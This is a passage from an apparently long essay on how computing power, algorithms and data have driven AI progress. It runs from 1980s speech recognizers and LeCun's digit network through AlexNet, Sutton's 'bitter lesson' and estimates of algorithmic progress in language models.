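| Tangora-20, 1987 | 20,000, with pauses | PC-AT, four signal-processor units | 5.4% | 0.94 seconds |

Harpy's grammar ruled out most word sequences in advance, so its low error rate doesn't make it a better recognizer than the Tangora. The Tangora's test sentences had perplexities of 160 and 250. Jelinek put the perplexity of the ARPA project's grammar at only about 2, but that figure may not apply to Harpy, because his sample sentences are about ships and Harpy's task was retrieving documents.

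The two Tangoras also took different tests. Averbuch and colleagues tried each machine on both sets of sentences:

| | Tangora-5 | Tangora-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences using only the 5,000 words | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Sentences using the 20,000 words | 10.2% | 5.4% |

On the more varied sentences, the larger system made about half as many errors. The smaller system's vocabulary lacked 6.2% of the words, so it was certain to get at least those wrong, and each missing word could also cause errors in the words next to it. With twice as many signal processors, the larger system could handle a larger vocabulary in the same time, so faster hardware improved accuracy as well as speed. But the seven test speakers all worked in the speech group, and the systems would probably have made more errors with new users.

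Weintraub, Murveit and colleagues (1990), in *Hardware for hidden Markov-model-based, large-vocabulary real-time speech recognition*, proposed special hardware for recognizing continuous speech with a 20,000-word vocabulary. Such hardware soon became unnecessary. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* describes real-time, large-vocabulary recognition on standard workstations, which it attributes to faster search algorithms and more powerful computers. The word error rate fell by more than a factor of five over the same decade.

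Baker and his wife Janet had founded a company, Dragon Systems, in 1982. It aimed to build the best recognizer that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. According to Reddy, in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, its main advantage was simplified algorithms that gave good accuracy for the computing power they used, rather than lower error rates. Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which accepted 100 words a minute without pauses, dates from 1997 (Spicer 2021, *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*).

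### Too little text for the trigrams

A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and one of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion. A full table for the Tangora-20, with one byte per sequence, would have taken 8 million megabytes. Its language model took 18 megabytes of disk, compared with 15 for the smaller Tangora, and still needed special software to read the disk fast enough.

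The number of possible sequences had grown 64-fold while the file grew by a fifth, probably because the program stored only sequences found in its training text. If so, a larger disk would not have helped much without more text.

People constantly say things that no collection of text contains. A pure trigram model gives an unseen sequence a probability of zero, so the recognizer is certain to get it wrong. Jelinek's group solved this by mixing three estimates:

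P = λ₃ × f(word | previous two) + λ₂ × f(word | previous one) + λ₁ × f(word),

where f is a frequency in the text and the weights λ add up to 1. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the three frequencies are 0, 0.02 and 0.001, the word gets a probability of 0.0061 instead of zero.

The same shortage affected the sound models. English has about 50 basic sounds, and each one changes with the sounds before and after it, which gives 125,000 possible combinations of three. Jelinek calls that an intolerable number to store or estimate. The group reduced it by using decision trees to merge similar combinations.

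Jelinek was sure at first that a model based on grammar would beat trigrams. His group tried several more elaborate language models, and some were better. But he concluded that the improvement from decision trees did not justify the extra complication, particularly once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text.

### Backpropagation

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, including weights in the earlier layers, which Rosenblatt's learning rule could not correct. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a weight of 2 and then a weight of 3, giving an output of 6, when the right answer is 5. Raising the second weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, and raising the first by 0.01 raises it by 0.03, because the second weight triples the change. Both weights should therefore go down, the first by more. In a larger network, the program likewise starts with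 the error at the output and multiplies backwards, layer by layer. The units need outputs that change smoothly, because an all-or-nothing output does not show which way to adjust the weights.

Seppo Linnainmaa published the calculation underlying backpropagation in 1970. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how useful it was for neural networks.

Backpropagation itself saves a great deal of computing. The simplest alternative is to change each adjustable number in the network slightly, one at a time, and run the network again to see how the output changes. LeCun's 1989 network had 9,760 of these numbers, so this would take 9,760 extra runs for each example. Backpropagation needs one run forwards and one backwards, which together take about as much computing as three forward runs, roughly 3,000 times less than the alternative.

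Early attempts were discouraging. In *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, Liu quotes the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who recalled building a network with other students after a talk by Hinton in about 1981. It learned exclusive-or, but they gave up after it ran for two days on their first real problem without settling on an answer. Norvig thinks a modern computer would probably have finished in five seconds. He may be right, but the cause could also have been badly chosen starting weights or a bug in the software, all of which the students had to write themselves. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning*, Dean (2022) lists free software tools alongside better hardware among the reasons for the field's later progress.

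### LeCun's digit reader, repeated 33 years later

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a convolutional network trained to read digits from US mail. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at many places in an image, so it needs fewer weights and doesn't have to learn separately what a stroke looks like in each part of the image.

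The network had about 1,000 units and learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. Training took 23 passes through the images, which lasted three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation. The trained network misread 5.0% of 2,007 new digits. A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), reported that a similar network could reach an error rate of 1% if it was allowed to reject about 9% of the digits as unclear.

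In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy repeated the experiment on a laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he reconstructed the data by shrinking digits from MNIST, a larger collection. Training took 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster than in 1989, and the error rate was 4.1%, compared with 5.0% in the original. The difference probably comes from the substitute images and from details that LeCun and colleagues left out of their paper.

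A 3,000-fold speedup in 33 years is one doubling every 2.9 years, slower than Moore's law. Karpathy estimated that a graphics processor could give another 100-fold speedup, but only if the program handled many examples at once. When he ran the original method on an A100, a powerful graphics processor, it ran slower than on the laptop, because the network was tiny and learned from one example at a time.

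Karpathy then improved the method step by step without enlarging the network:

| Change | Passes through the data | Test errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 method, repeated | 23 | 82 | 4.09% |
| Error measure designed for choosing between classes | 23 | 87 | 4.38% |
| Modern rule for adjusting the weights | 23 | 72 | 3.59% |
| Randomly shifting images by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 | 2.19% |
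| Dropout and rectified units | 80 | 32 | 1.59% |

Dropout switches off some units at random during training so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. A rectified unit outputs its total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Karpathy found that rectified units made little difference on their own, so most of the last improvement came from dropout.

He also tried more data, increasing the training set from 7,291 examples to 50,000. This gives four combinations of method and data:

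| | 7,291 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

New methods alone cut the error rate by 2.5 percentage points and more data alone cut it by 1.35, but both together cut it by only 2.84. Their benefits partly overlapped because shifting the images, using dropout and adding more examples all stop a network from memorising its training examples. In chess, by contrast, faster hardware and alpha-beta pruning each made the other more useful. Methods account for 70% of the improvement and data for 30% when their contributions are averaged over the two possible orders of adding them, as in the Shapley value.

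The improvements required more computing, but the faster computer did not directly lower these error rates, since the same program would have produced the same network on the 1989 workstation, only later. At 1989 speed, 80 passes instead of 23 would have taken over ten days, and Karpathy's 100 passes through the larger data set would have taken three months. The workstation would have had enough memory, because 50,000 images take 13 megabytes at one byte per pixel and Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1* reports that it had 64 megabytes.

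Finding the improvements would have taken longer still. The five versions in Karpathy's step-by-step table took about 14 minutes in total on a laptop and would have taken 27 days on the SUN. He also tried other ideas that didn't work. And he knew which methods to try because thousands of researchers had spent 33 years testing them on faster and faster machines.

His percentages are approximate. The step from 1.59% to 1.25% is a difference of eight digits out of 2,007, and he judged every change on the same test images, which tends to make the final result look better than it is. The experiment also favours methods over hardware because he kept the network small. He thought any further large improvement would need a bigger network, and that in 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

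### TD-Gammon

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM avoided the shortage of examples by having his program, TD-Gammon, learn backgammon from games against itself. After each move it adjusted its score for the previous position towards its score for the new one, much as Samuel's checkers program had done. But Tesauro used backpropagation to adjust a neural network, which could combine features of the position in ways that Samuel's weighted sum could not.

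Backgammon is poorly suited to deep search. Two dice can fall in 21 ways, and each roll allows about 20 moves, so every ply multiplies the number of positions by around 400. A machine a thousand times faster would search little more than one ply deeper. A good evaluation function was therefore much more valuable than speed during play.

Speed was still essential for learning. An early version of TD-Gammon played 300,000 training games, and version 2.1 played 1.5 million. Version 2.1 finished one point behind Bill Robertie, a former world champion, over 40 games. Samuel's program took about 16 hours to play 28 games. At that pace, 1.5 million games would have taken about 98 years.

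Similar methods worked much less well in chess and Go at the time, so success did not depend on computing power alone. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair argued in the late 1990s that much of the success in backgammon came from the game itself, because the dice lead a program into varied positions even when it plays badly. They trained a respectable player with a much cruder method that made random changes to the weights and kept the ones that won.

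### Graphics processors

LeCun's digit readers were a commercial success. By the mid-1990s, banks were using them to process cheques. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes an estimate that at one point they read over 10% of cheques deposited in the United States. But attempts to use neural networks on larger and more complex images went badly.

The necessary computing power came from graphics processors, which were built for computer games. They have hundreds of simple arithmetic units that work simultaneously on different parts of a picture. Neural networks mostly perform multiplications that don't depend on each other, so the same chips suited them, and demand from gamers had already made the chips cheap. Sara Hooker later called such luck a "hardware lottery".

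Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng measured how much graphics processors sped up training in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). For large networks, their graphics processor was up to 70 times faster than a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million adjustable numbers took about a day instead of several weeks. They trained their networks one layer at a time, a newer method that many researchers then considered necessary for deep networks.

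In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Dan Ciresan and colleagues trained non-convolutional networks with ordinary backpropagation. They stretched and rotated the training images slightly before each pass so that a network never trained on the same image twice. Their largest network, which had 12 million weights, misread 0.35% of the MNIST test digits, a record at the time.

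Training took nearly five days on a graphics processor, which was up to 40 times faster than an ordinary processor. The same training might have taken half a year on an ordinary processor. This is strong evidence that hardware mattered, because the learning method was over twenty years old. The distorted images were another benefit of speed, since the computer was in effect generating extra data.

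### AlexNet and the supply of images

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. Programs had to assign photographs to 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's first five guesses. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's network. It trained on 1.2 million photographs for five to six days on two graphics cards made for gamers.

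Pinecone describes AlexNet as the first entry in the ImageNet contest with an error rate below 25%, and says it beat the nearest competitor by 9.8 percentage points. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported a gap of 10.9 points, 15.3% against 26.2%. The 9.8-point gap matches their 16.4% result, for an average of five networks trained only on the contest's images. Adding two networks that had first trained on a larger collection lowered the rate to 15.3%, so about one point of the lead came from extra data.

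Nobody could have assembled such a data set in 1989. At the size AlexNet used, 1.2 million colour images take up 180 gigabytes uncompressed. Storing them in 1989 would have cost nearly $2 million, at around $10 a megabyte for disk space. By 2012 the same space cost perhaps $20. Networks had also improved. The Tangora's remote workstations used modems that sent 2,400 bits a second, which would have taken 19 years to transfer the images. A connection of 10 megabits a second would take 40 hours.

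Cheap storage and fast networks also let researchers get pictures and help from the public. Millions of people with digital cameras had put their photographs on the web. To create ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li's group collected candidate pictures through search engines and paid tens of thousands of people over the internet to check the labels. Part of the growth in data therefore came indirectly from hardware progress, although someone still had to decide that such a large collection was worth making.

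### Were computers "millions of times too slow"?

Hinton later said in talks that backpropagation had disappointed people in the 1980s because computers were "millions of times too slow" and labelled data sets were thousands of times too small. Danny Hillis, who founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines in 1983, says in Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong* that his Connection Machine was thousands of times too slow for neural networks, or perhaps a million times, and that the algorithms were much the same as today's.

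Comparing LeCun's network with AlexNet gives a check on these figures. The 1989 network needed about 64,000 multiplications per image and processed 168,000 images during training, counting repeats. AlexNet needed about 700 million multiplications per image and went through its 1.2 million images roughly 90 times, so its training took about 7 million times as much computation. Training AlexNet on the SUN would have taken about 58,000 years. Allowing for the difference in training time between the two networks, the 2012 hardware ran the computation nearly 4 million times faster.

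Hinton's figure for computing power is therefore about right for recognising photographs. AlexNet was trained on 165 times as many images, and each contained nearly 600 times as many numbers, so the total data increased about 100,000-fold. Hinton's figure for data, "thousands of times", is between the increase in images and the increase in total data.

How much faster computers needed to be depended on the task, and his figure is far too high for reading digits. LeCun's network worked after three days of training in 1989, and Karpathy's improved version would have needed less than two weeks on the same machine.

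Hinton also said that researchers had chosen the starting weights badly and used the wrong kind of unit. Both problems become serious as networks get deeper. If each layer halves the signal, ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, ten layers make it about 58 times larger. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a formula for starting weights that keeps the signal roughly constant from layer to layer.

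The smooth units of the 1980s had a related problem because their output levels off when the total is large. At a total of 3, the slope of the usual curve is about 0.01, so an error passing back through two such units shrinks by a factor of 10,000 and the early layers hardly learn. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 for any positive total. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a small test network with rectified units reached the same training error six times faster than one with smooth units. If the same was true of AlexNet, its six days of training would have taken over a month with smooth units.

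A sixfold saving is tiny compared with a speedup of 4 million, but dropout also limited how much AlexNet memorised its training images. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that the network memorised them to a harmful extent without dropout, which roughly doubled the training time. Faster hardware could not have solved this problem, because more computing on the same images would have made the memorising worse.

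Dropout and rectified units were simple enough to program in 1989. Researchers had less reason to look for them, because the networks they could train were too shallow for weak error signals to matter much. Karpathy noted that several later inventions also help only in much larger networks. Hinton and Hillis both had some stake in blaming the computers, since that explanation implies their early ideas were right. They have a good case for backpropagation and convolutional networks, but AlexNet would not have worked nearly as well with only the methods of 1989.

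## The argument that computing power drives progress in AI

Hinton and Hillis blamed slow computers after faster ones had arrived, but the roboticist Hans Moravec had done so beforehand. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976), then a student of McCarthy's at Stanford, argued that computers were about a million times too slow to match a human brain, and that the shortage of computing power was distorting AI research. Four decades later, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), drew a general rule from the history of AI about which methods succeed.

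### A computer a million times too slow

Moravec began with human vision. He estimated that it performs 10,000 simple operations every second, such as looking for edges, and that each operation covers an image of a million points. His laboratory's PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this factor to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to the whole image. A separate estimate for the whole brain, based on 40 billion neurons that could each change state a thousand times a second, implied that it was about a million times as powerful as the computer.

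Moravec compared AI to early aviation. A plane with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can learn to build good wings by flying bad aeroplanes. So he wanted faster computers partly to help researchers find better methods, by letting them test competing ideas that were too slow to run in 1976.

McCarthy replied the same month, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would necessarily produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power, and thought that existing computers could achieve it if people programmed them well enough. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, and a newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time,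 so McCarthy argued that if only speed was missing, Moravec could have left a brute-force vision program running and shown that it worked.

This is a good objection to Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, a claim McCarthy called simply false. It is weaker against the claim that slow computers held up research. At nine hours a picture, testing one program on a thousand pictures would take about a year, and a researcher would need many such tests to find out which ideas worked.

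The two men disagreed less than their slogans suggest. McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to AI may well include the million-fold increase. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec allowed that existing hardware could plausibly be enough for reasoning, but not for sight and hearing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second.

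### Thirty years at the same speed

General computing power grew a hundred-thousand-fold from 1960 to 1990, according to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, but AI researchers saw almost none of the increase. A typical AI program had about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) throughout. Early AI groups had some of the largest computers in existence. Later groups had less money and more researchers, so they took hardware progress in the form of cheaper computers instead of faster ones:

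| Period | Typical machine | Approximate price | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 or PDP-6 | A few million dollars | Under 1 |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 |

Speed was not quite constant. Mac Hack's PDP-6 carried out about 250,000 instructions a second, so a 1-MIPS workstation was about four times as fast. A fourfold increase is still very small compared with a factor of 100,000.

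Chess was the most visible exception, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Moravec attributed the rise of chess programs above all to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore, but also to a "handful of good ideas", stored openings and endings, and well-adjusted scoring. He thought most of AI made little progress during this period.

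That contrast is better evidence than a single rising trend, because chess and the rest of AI had different amounts of computing power over the same decades. But chess might have progressed faster even on equal hardware, because it also attracted talented programmers and machine designers, and it has exact rules and a clear measure of success. Other areas of AI still produced new ideas during the years at 1 MIPS, including Harpy and the use of backpropagation in neural networks.

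After 1990 the computing power available to an AI program roughly doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and Moravec pointed to successes in speech recognition, text reading and robot driving. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

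Moravec's forecasts were less accurate than his diagnosis. In 1976 he expected a million dollars to buy the computing power of a human brain within ten years, or roughly one PDP-10 per dollar. By his own later figures, the power of a PDP-10 still cost $1,000 in 1990. He also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from a trillion operations a second in the 1970s to 100 trillion in 1998, when he predicted that home computers would reach that level before 2030.

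He thought Deep Blue supported the new estimate. He rated its chess-playing power at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and considered it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent measurement of that fraction, so the comparison is very weak evidence for the estimate.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective, "and by a large margin". His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

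1. The cost of computing keeps falling exponentially.
2. General methods, by which he means search and learning, keep improving as they get more compute.
3. Programs built on human knowledge of a task do well at first, but then stop improving and can even hold back progress.
4. In the long run, therefore, search and learning win.

The lesson is bitter because human knowledge helps in the short run. A research project usually ends before computers have become much faster, so building in knowledge is a sensible way to get results. Sutton thinks researchers who do this tend not to prepare for more compute as well, because the two compete for their time and because built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

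Moravec's history of text-reading programs describes a shift from hand-written methods toward learning as computers became faster. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from programs carefully written by hand. At 10 MIPS, good text readers still relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. On this account, the researchers who built knowledge into their programs were making good use of the computers they had.

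### Will computing keep getting cheaper?

The falling cost of computing is the best supported of Sutton's premises, at least for the twentieth century. By Moravec's figures, computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks questioned in *A Better Lesson* whether this growth in computing power would continue. He wrote that some computer architects thought the doubling time for a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. Faster machines had also been using more electricity since about 2006. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and small robots could not carry that much hardware.

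Moravec had answered similar warnings in 1998, writing that engineers had predicted the end of chip progress in the mid-1970s and again in 1996, and that progress sped up after the first prediction. But earlier mistaken predictions don't show that the next one will be wrong, since engineers had to find a particular solution to each limit. A laboratory can also get more compute by spending more money, which would keep search and learning improving for a while, but Sutton's argument relies on compute getting cheaper.

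### Search and learning in four fields

Faster computers improved search in chess, although Heinz found that each additional ply improved play less than the one before. In speech recognition and vision, more compute let programs learn from more examples. Go is a harder test of the argument, because the search methods that worked in chess did poorly there.

Thompson and colleagues point out that after one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go. Go programs improved greatly after 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays out many partly random games from a position, giving more trials to moves that have done well so far. In 2008 the creators of the Go program MoGo ran it on supercomputers.

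DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Its success supports Sutton's view that search and learning matter most, but a faster machine running Deep Blue's search would not have been enough. Researchers first had to invent a form of search that could make good use of the extra computing power.

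Sutton describes the ARPA speech project of the 1970s as a victory for statistical methods that did much more computation, but the most successful program, Harpy, also relied on a restrictive grammar and needed less computation than the statistical Dragon. Later work fits Sutton's account better. Jelinek, who had expected grammar to work better, came to prefer simple counts of word sequences. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II, from 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits, over a hundred times the computing power that had been typical in AI.

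Computer vision is Sutton's clearest example. Programmers used to design the features a program looked for, such as edges or SIFT features, which summarise the pattern around selected points in an image. AlexNet learned its features from examples and won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin.

### Does built-in knowledge stop helping?

Samuel's checkers program, which could not improve beyond the limits of his list of terms, is a good example of the plateau Sutton describes.

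Deep Blue fits this argument less well. Sutton attributes its victory to "massive, deep search" and calls the approach simpler than its knowledge-based rivals. The search was massive, but most of each chip's area was used to evaluate positions by features that people had chosen. Sutton notes that learning did not play a big role in the 1997 program, so Deep Blue won the match by combining search with human knowledge.

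Chess programs with hand-written evaluation functions also kept improving for more than twenty years after Deep Blue, up to Stockfish 11. Stockfish's developers then switched to a neural network, as Sutton would have predicted. They had already relied so heavily on test games that it is hard to say whether the earlier program is an example of human knowledge or of learning from computation.

Sutton also doesn't say how long the long run is. A knowledge-based program that is still ahead after ten or twenty years doesn't refute him, because the general method may need more time.

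### McCarthy's complaint about Deep Blue

McCarthy was unimpressed by Deep Blue for a different reason. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in *Science*, he called its victory the culmination of a 22-year engineering effort and also "a major sporting event". In a draft eight years earlier, McCarthy (1989) recalled that Alexander Kronrod had proposed chess as the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study heredity. McCarthy complained that chess programmers had rarely pursued scientific aims like the geneticists' and that their work had become more like a sport and a business. Deep Thought had just beaten a grandmaster, but it used millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster did.

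Later programs support part of this criticism, since Pocket Fritz reached grandmaster level with far less search than Deep Blue. But programmers had not found all the methods this required by 1997, and fast computers helped them find the rest.

The experts who doubted brute force also underestimated what it could achieve. After Kasparov won in 1996, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. A year later, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that he had been wrong.

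McCarthy wanted chess to teach researchers something about intelligence, whereas Sutton's argument is about which programs perform best, so both can be right about Deep Blue. After AlphaZero, Kasparov argued that chess was still a laboratory for studying thought, even though machines had long surpassed people. AlphaZero used enormous computing power, but its learning method also worked for other games, so it came closer than Deep Blue to what McCarthy wanted.

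### Human design in networks and data

Brooks accepted that AI had made progress with more computing power, but thought Sutton had overlooked how much human work the successful systems contained. His main example was the convolutional network, whose designers built in the ability to recognise an object anywhere in an image. He thought a network that had to learn this ability would need many orders of magnitude more computation to train.

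LeCun's 1989 network performed about 64,000 multiplications per image with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, because it used the same weights in many places. With a separate weight for each multiplication, it would have had over six times as many numbers to learn from the same 7,291 examples.

More compute can partly replace designs such as convolution, as Ciresan's record-setting networks without it showed. But his group also trained those networks on distorted images, which relied on the human knowledge that a slightly stretched or rotated 4 is still a 4.

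Brooks also pointed out that people choose and label the training images, which he considered "just as much building knowledge in" as programming it directly. He cited a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. A person would not make that mistake, he wrote, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Recognising a colour under different lighting is difficult, and Brooks doubted that tens of millions of images were enough to teach it. He wanted comparisons of AI methods to count their total cost, including human design, electricity and training that only very large companies could afford.

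Sutton had already acknowledged that modern vision networks contain convolution and "certain kinds of invariances". He argued that they contain much less human knowledge than earlier programs and perform better. One commenter on Brooks's post concluded that both men were right, because learned image filters had beaten hand-designed ones but people still needed better ways to build knowledge into networks without ruling out correct answers.

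The strength of Sutton's argument also depends on how widely a piece of knowledge applies. His case is much stronger against a formula for king safety, which helps only with chess, than against convolution, which helps with digits, photographs and many other kinds of image.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Good ideas can then look like failures. Backpropagation is a plausible example, since it disappointed many researchers before they had graphics processors.

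Sutton infers from past successes that search and learning are the best methods, but the methods that succeeded also had to suit the machines that people could buy. LeCun's original training method, for instance, suits a graphics processor badly because it learns from one example at a time. A researcher with such a processor would prefer a method that handled many examples at once, even if LeCun's method learned more from each example.

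Hooker warned that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try unusual ideas. A post on Computer Architecture Today applies her argument to current chips, which are exceptionally good at multiplying the large tables of numbers that neural networks use. Methods that need other operations are at a disadvantage before anyone has tested them properly. Brooks made the related point that a chip designed for one network structure may be of little use for the next problem.

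Sutton could reply that researchers have to work with the computers that exist, so a method that can't use them is of little practical value. That is a fair answer for someone choosing a project today, but it doesn't show that the same methods would have won if manufacturers had built different chips.

### Measurements in five fields

Thompson and colleagues provide a numerical test of how closely performance follows computing power. For each field they fitted the formula

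performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power),

where b is the gain from ten times as much computing power. They then calculated how much of the variation in performance the formula explained:

| Field | Data points | Variation explained | Gain from ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 88% | 242 Elo points |
| Go | 104 | 49% | 246 Elo points |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | 73% to 94% | About 0.3 °F less error |
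| Protein folding | 5 | 87% | 6.7 points out of 100 |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | 85% | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

Steady progress required exponential growth in computing power because performance improved with the logarithm of that power. If going from 1 unit of computing power to 10 improves a forecast by a third of a degree, the next third takes another 90 units and the one after that another 900. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height requires eight times as much computation.

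Between 1972 and 2017 the average error in US three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F to 3.0 °F. Computing power grew by about 48% a year, or roughly 50-million-fold (7.7 factors of ten) over the period. At a third of a degree for each tenfold increase, this growth accounts for about 2.5 of the 2.8 degrees. Meteorologists would like to divide the atmosphere into blocks one kilometre wide and make other refinements, which would take 2,000 times as much computing power. At the same rate, that would reduce the error by only another 1.1 degrees.

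A close fit does not by itself show that computing power caused the improvement, so Thompson and colleagues rely on engineers' experiments for evidence of causation. The US weather agency, for example, tests whether a longer calculation gives a better forecast before it pays for a faster computer. Such tests show that more computing power helps, but not how much of the historical improvement it caused.

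The percentages also depend on the formula. When Thompson and colleagues used the logarithm of the Elo rating instead of the rating itself, the share explained by computing power fell from 88% to 80% in chess and rose from 49% to 63% in Go. They state that the contribution of computing power implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it. The lower share in Go is consistent with the large improvement from Monte Carlo tree search.

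The results for two of the fields rest on little data. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract computing power figures for only five programs. In oil exploration, they had hoped to study four companies but kept only BP, because two of the others had too few data points and Chevron's success rate jumped implausibly between 0% and 100%. The 85% for BP also applies only to what remained after they removed a general decline in success as the easier sites ran out.

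### Problems that leave no success story

Sutton's four examples are all fields in which search or learning eventually succeeded. Choosing cases this way may make compute look more reliable than it is, because it leaves out problems where a lot of compute produced little progress. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that scale has kept succeeding but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for this to continue.

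The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* mentions a study that found "a strong adherence" to the principles of Sutton's lesson in twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference. The study covers far more work than a few famous successes, but it may still leave out failures because conferences mostly publish methods that worked.

Moravec compared growing computer power to a flood that covers the lowlands of arithmetic first, then the foothills of chess and theorem proving, and finally the peaks of movement and social interaction. On this view, problems remain unsolved because computers are not yet powerful enough. That explanation could excuse any failure, but it is sometimes wrong. A single-layer perceptron cannot learn exclusive-or, however fast the computer. A fair test would choose the problems in advance, increase the computing power and report the failures as well as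 the successes.

Language models, which learn to predict text, are a disputed example of the bitter lesson. Cook's *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* cites another writer's articles that present OpenAI's GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 3 as wins for it. Both models use a general learning method and a lot of compute, as Sutton recommends. But they learn from text that people wrote, and Sutton ended his 2019 essay by calling for agents "that can discover like we can", rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered. AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of the game, fits that description better than a model trained to predict human writing. A language model that also learned by trial and error, from results it could check itself, would come closer.

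## Compute and algorithms in the progress of neural networks since 2012

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute used for language models grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, and that better methods had the effect of a further 22,000-fold increase. By comparison, chess computers became 14 million times faster in the 46 years from the Ferranti Mark 1 to Deep Blue. In neural networks, as in chess, gains from hardware and algorithms multiply each other, but most of the growth in compute now comes from larger budgets rather than cheaper computing.

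### What a compute-equivalent gain measures

A compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement in method as a multiple of compute. Ho and colleagues estimated this gain for the transformer, a network design from 2017 that became standard for language models, by comparing 103 models that used it with 127 that did not. They put the gain at 7.2, so if an older design needs 7.2 × 10^21 operations to predict text with a certain accuracy, a transformer needs 10^21.

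A laboratory able to run 7.2 × 10^21 operations would probably use them all to train a transformer. The model would be as good as one of the older design trained with 7.2 times as many operations, or about 5.2 × 10^22.

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods were worth a doubling of compute every 8.4 months. At that rate, the transformer's estimated 7.2-fold gain, or 2.85 doublings, equals about two years of progress. The 95% range for that gain is 3.3 to 45.7, so the transformer could have been worth anywhere from about one year to nearly four.

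### Image recognition

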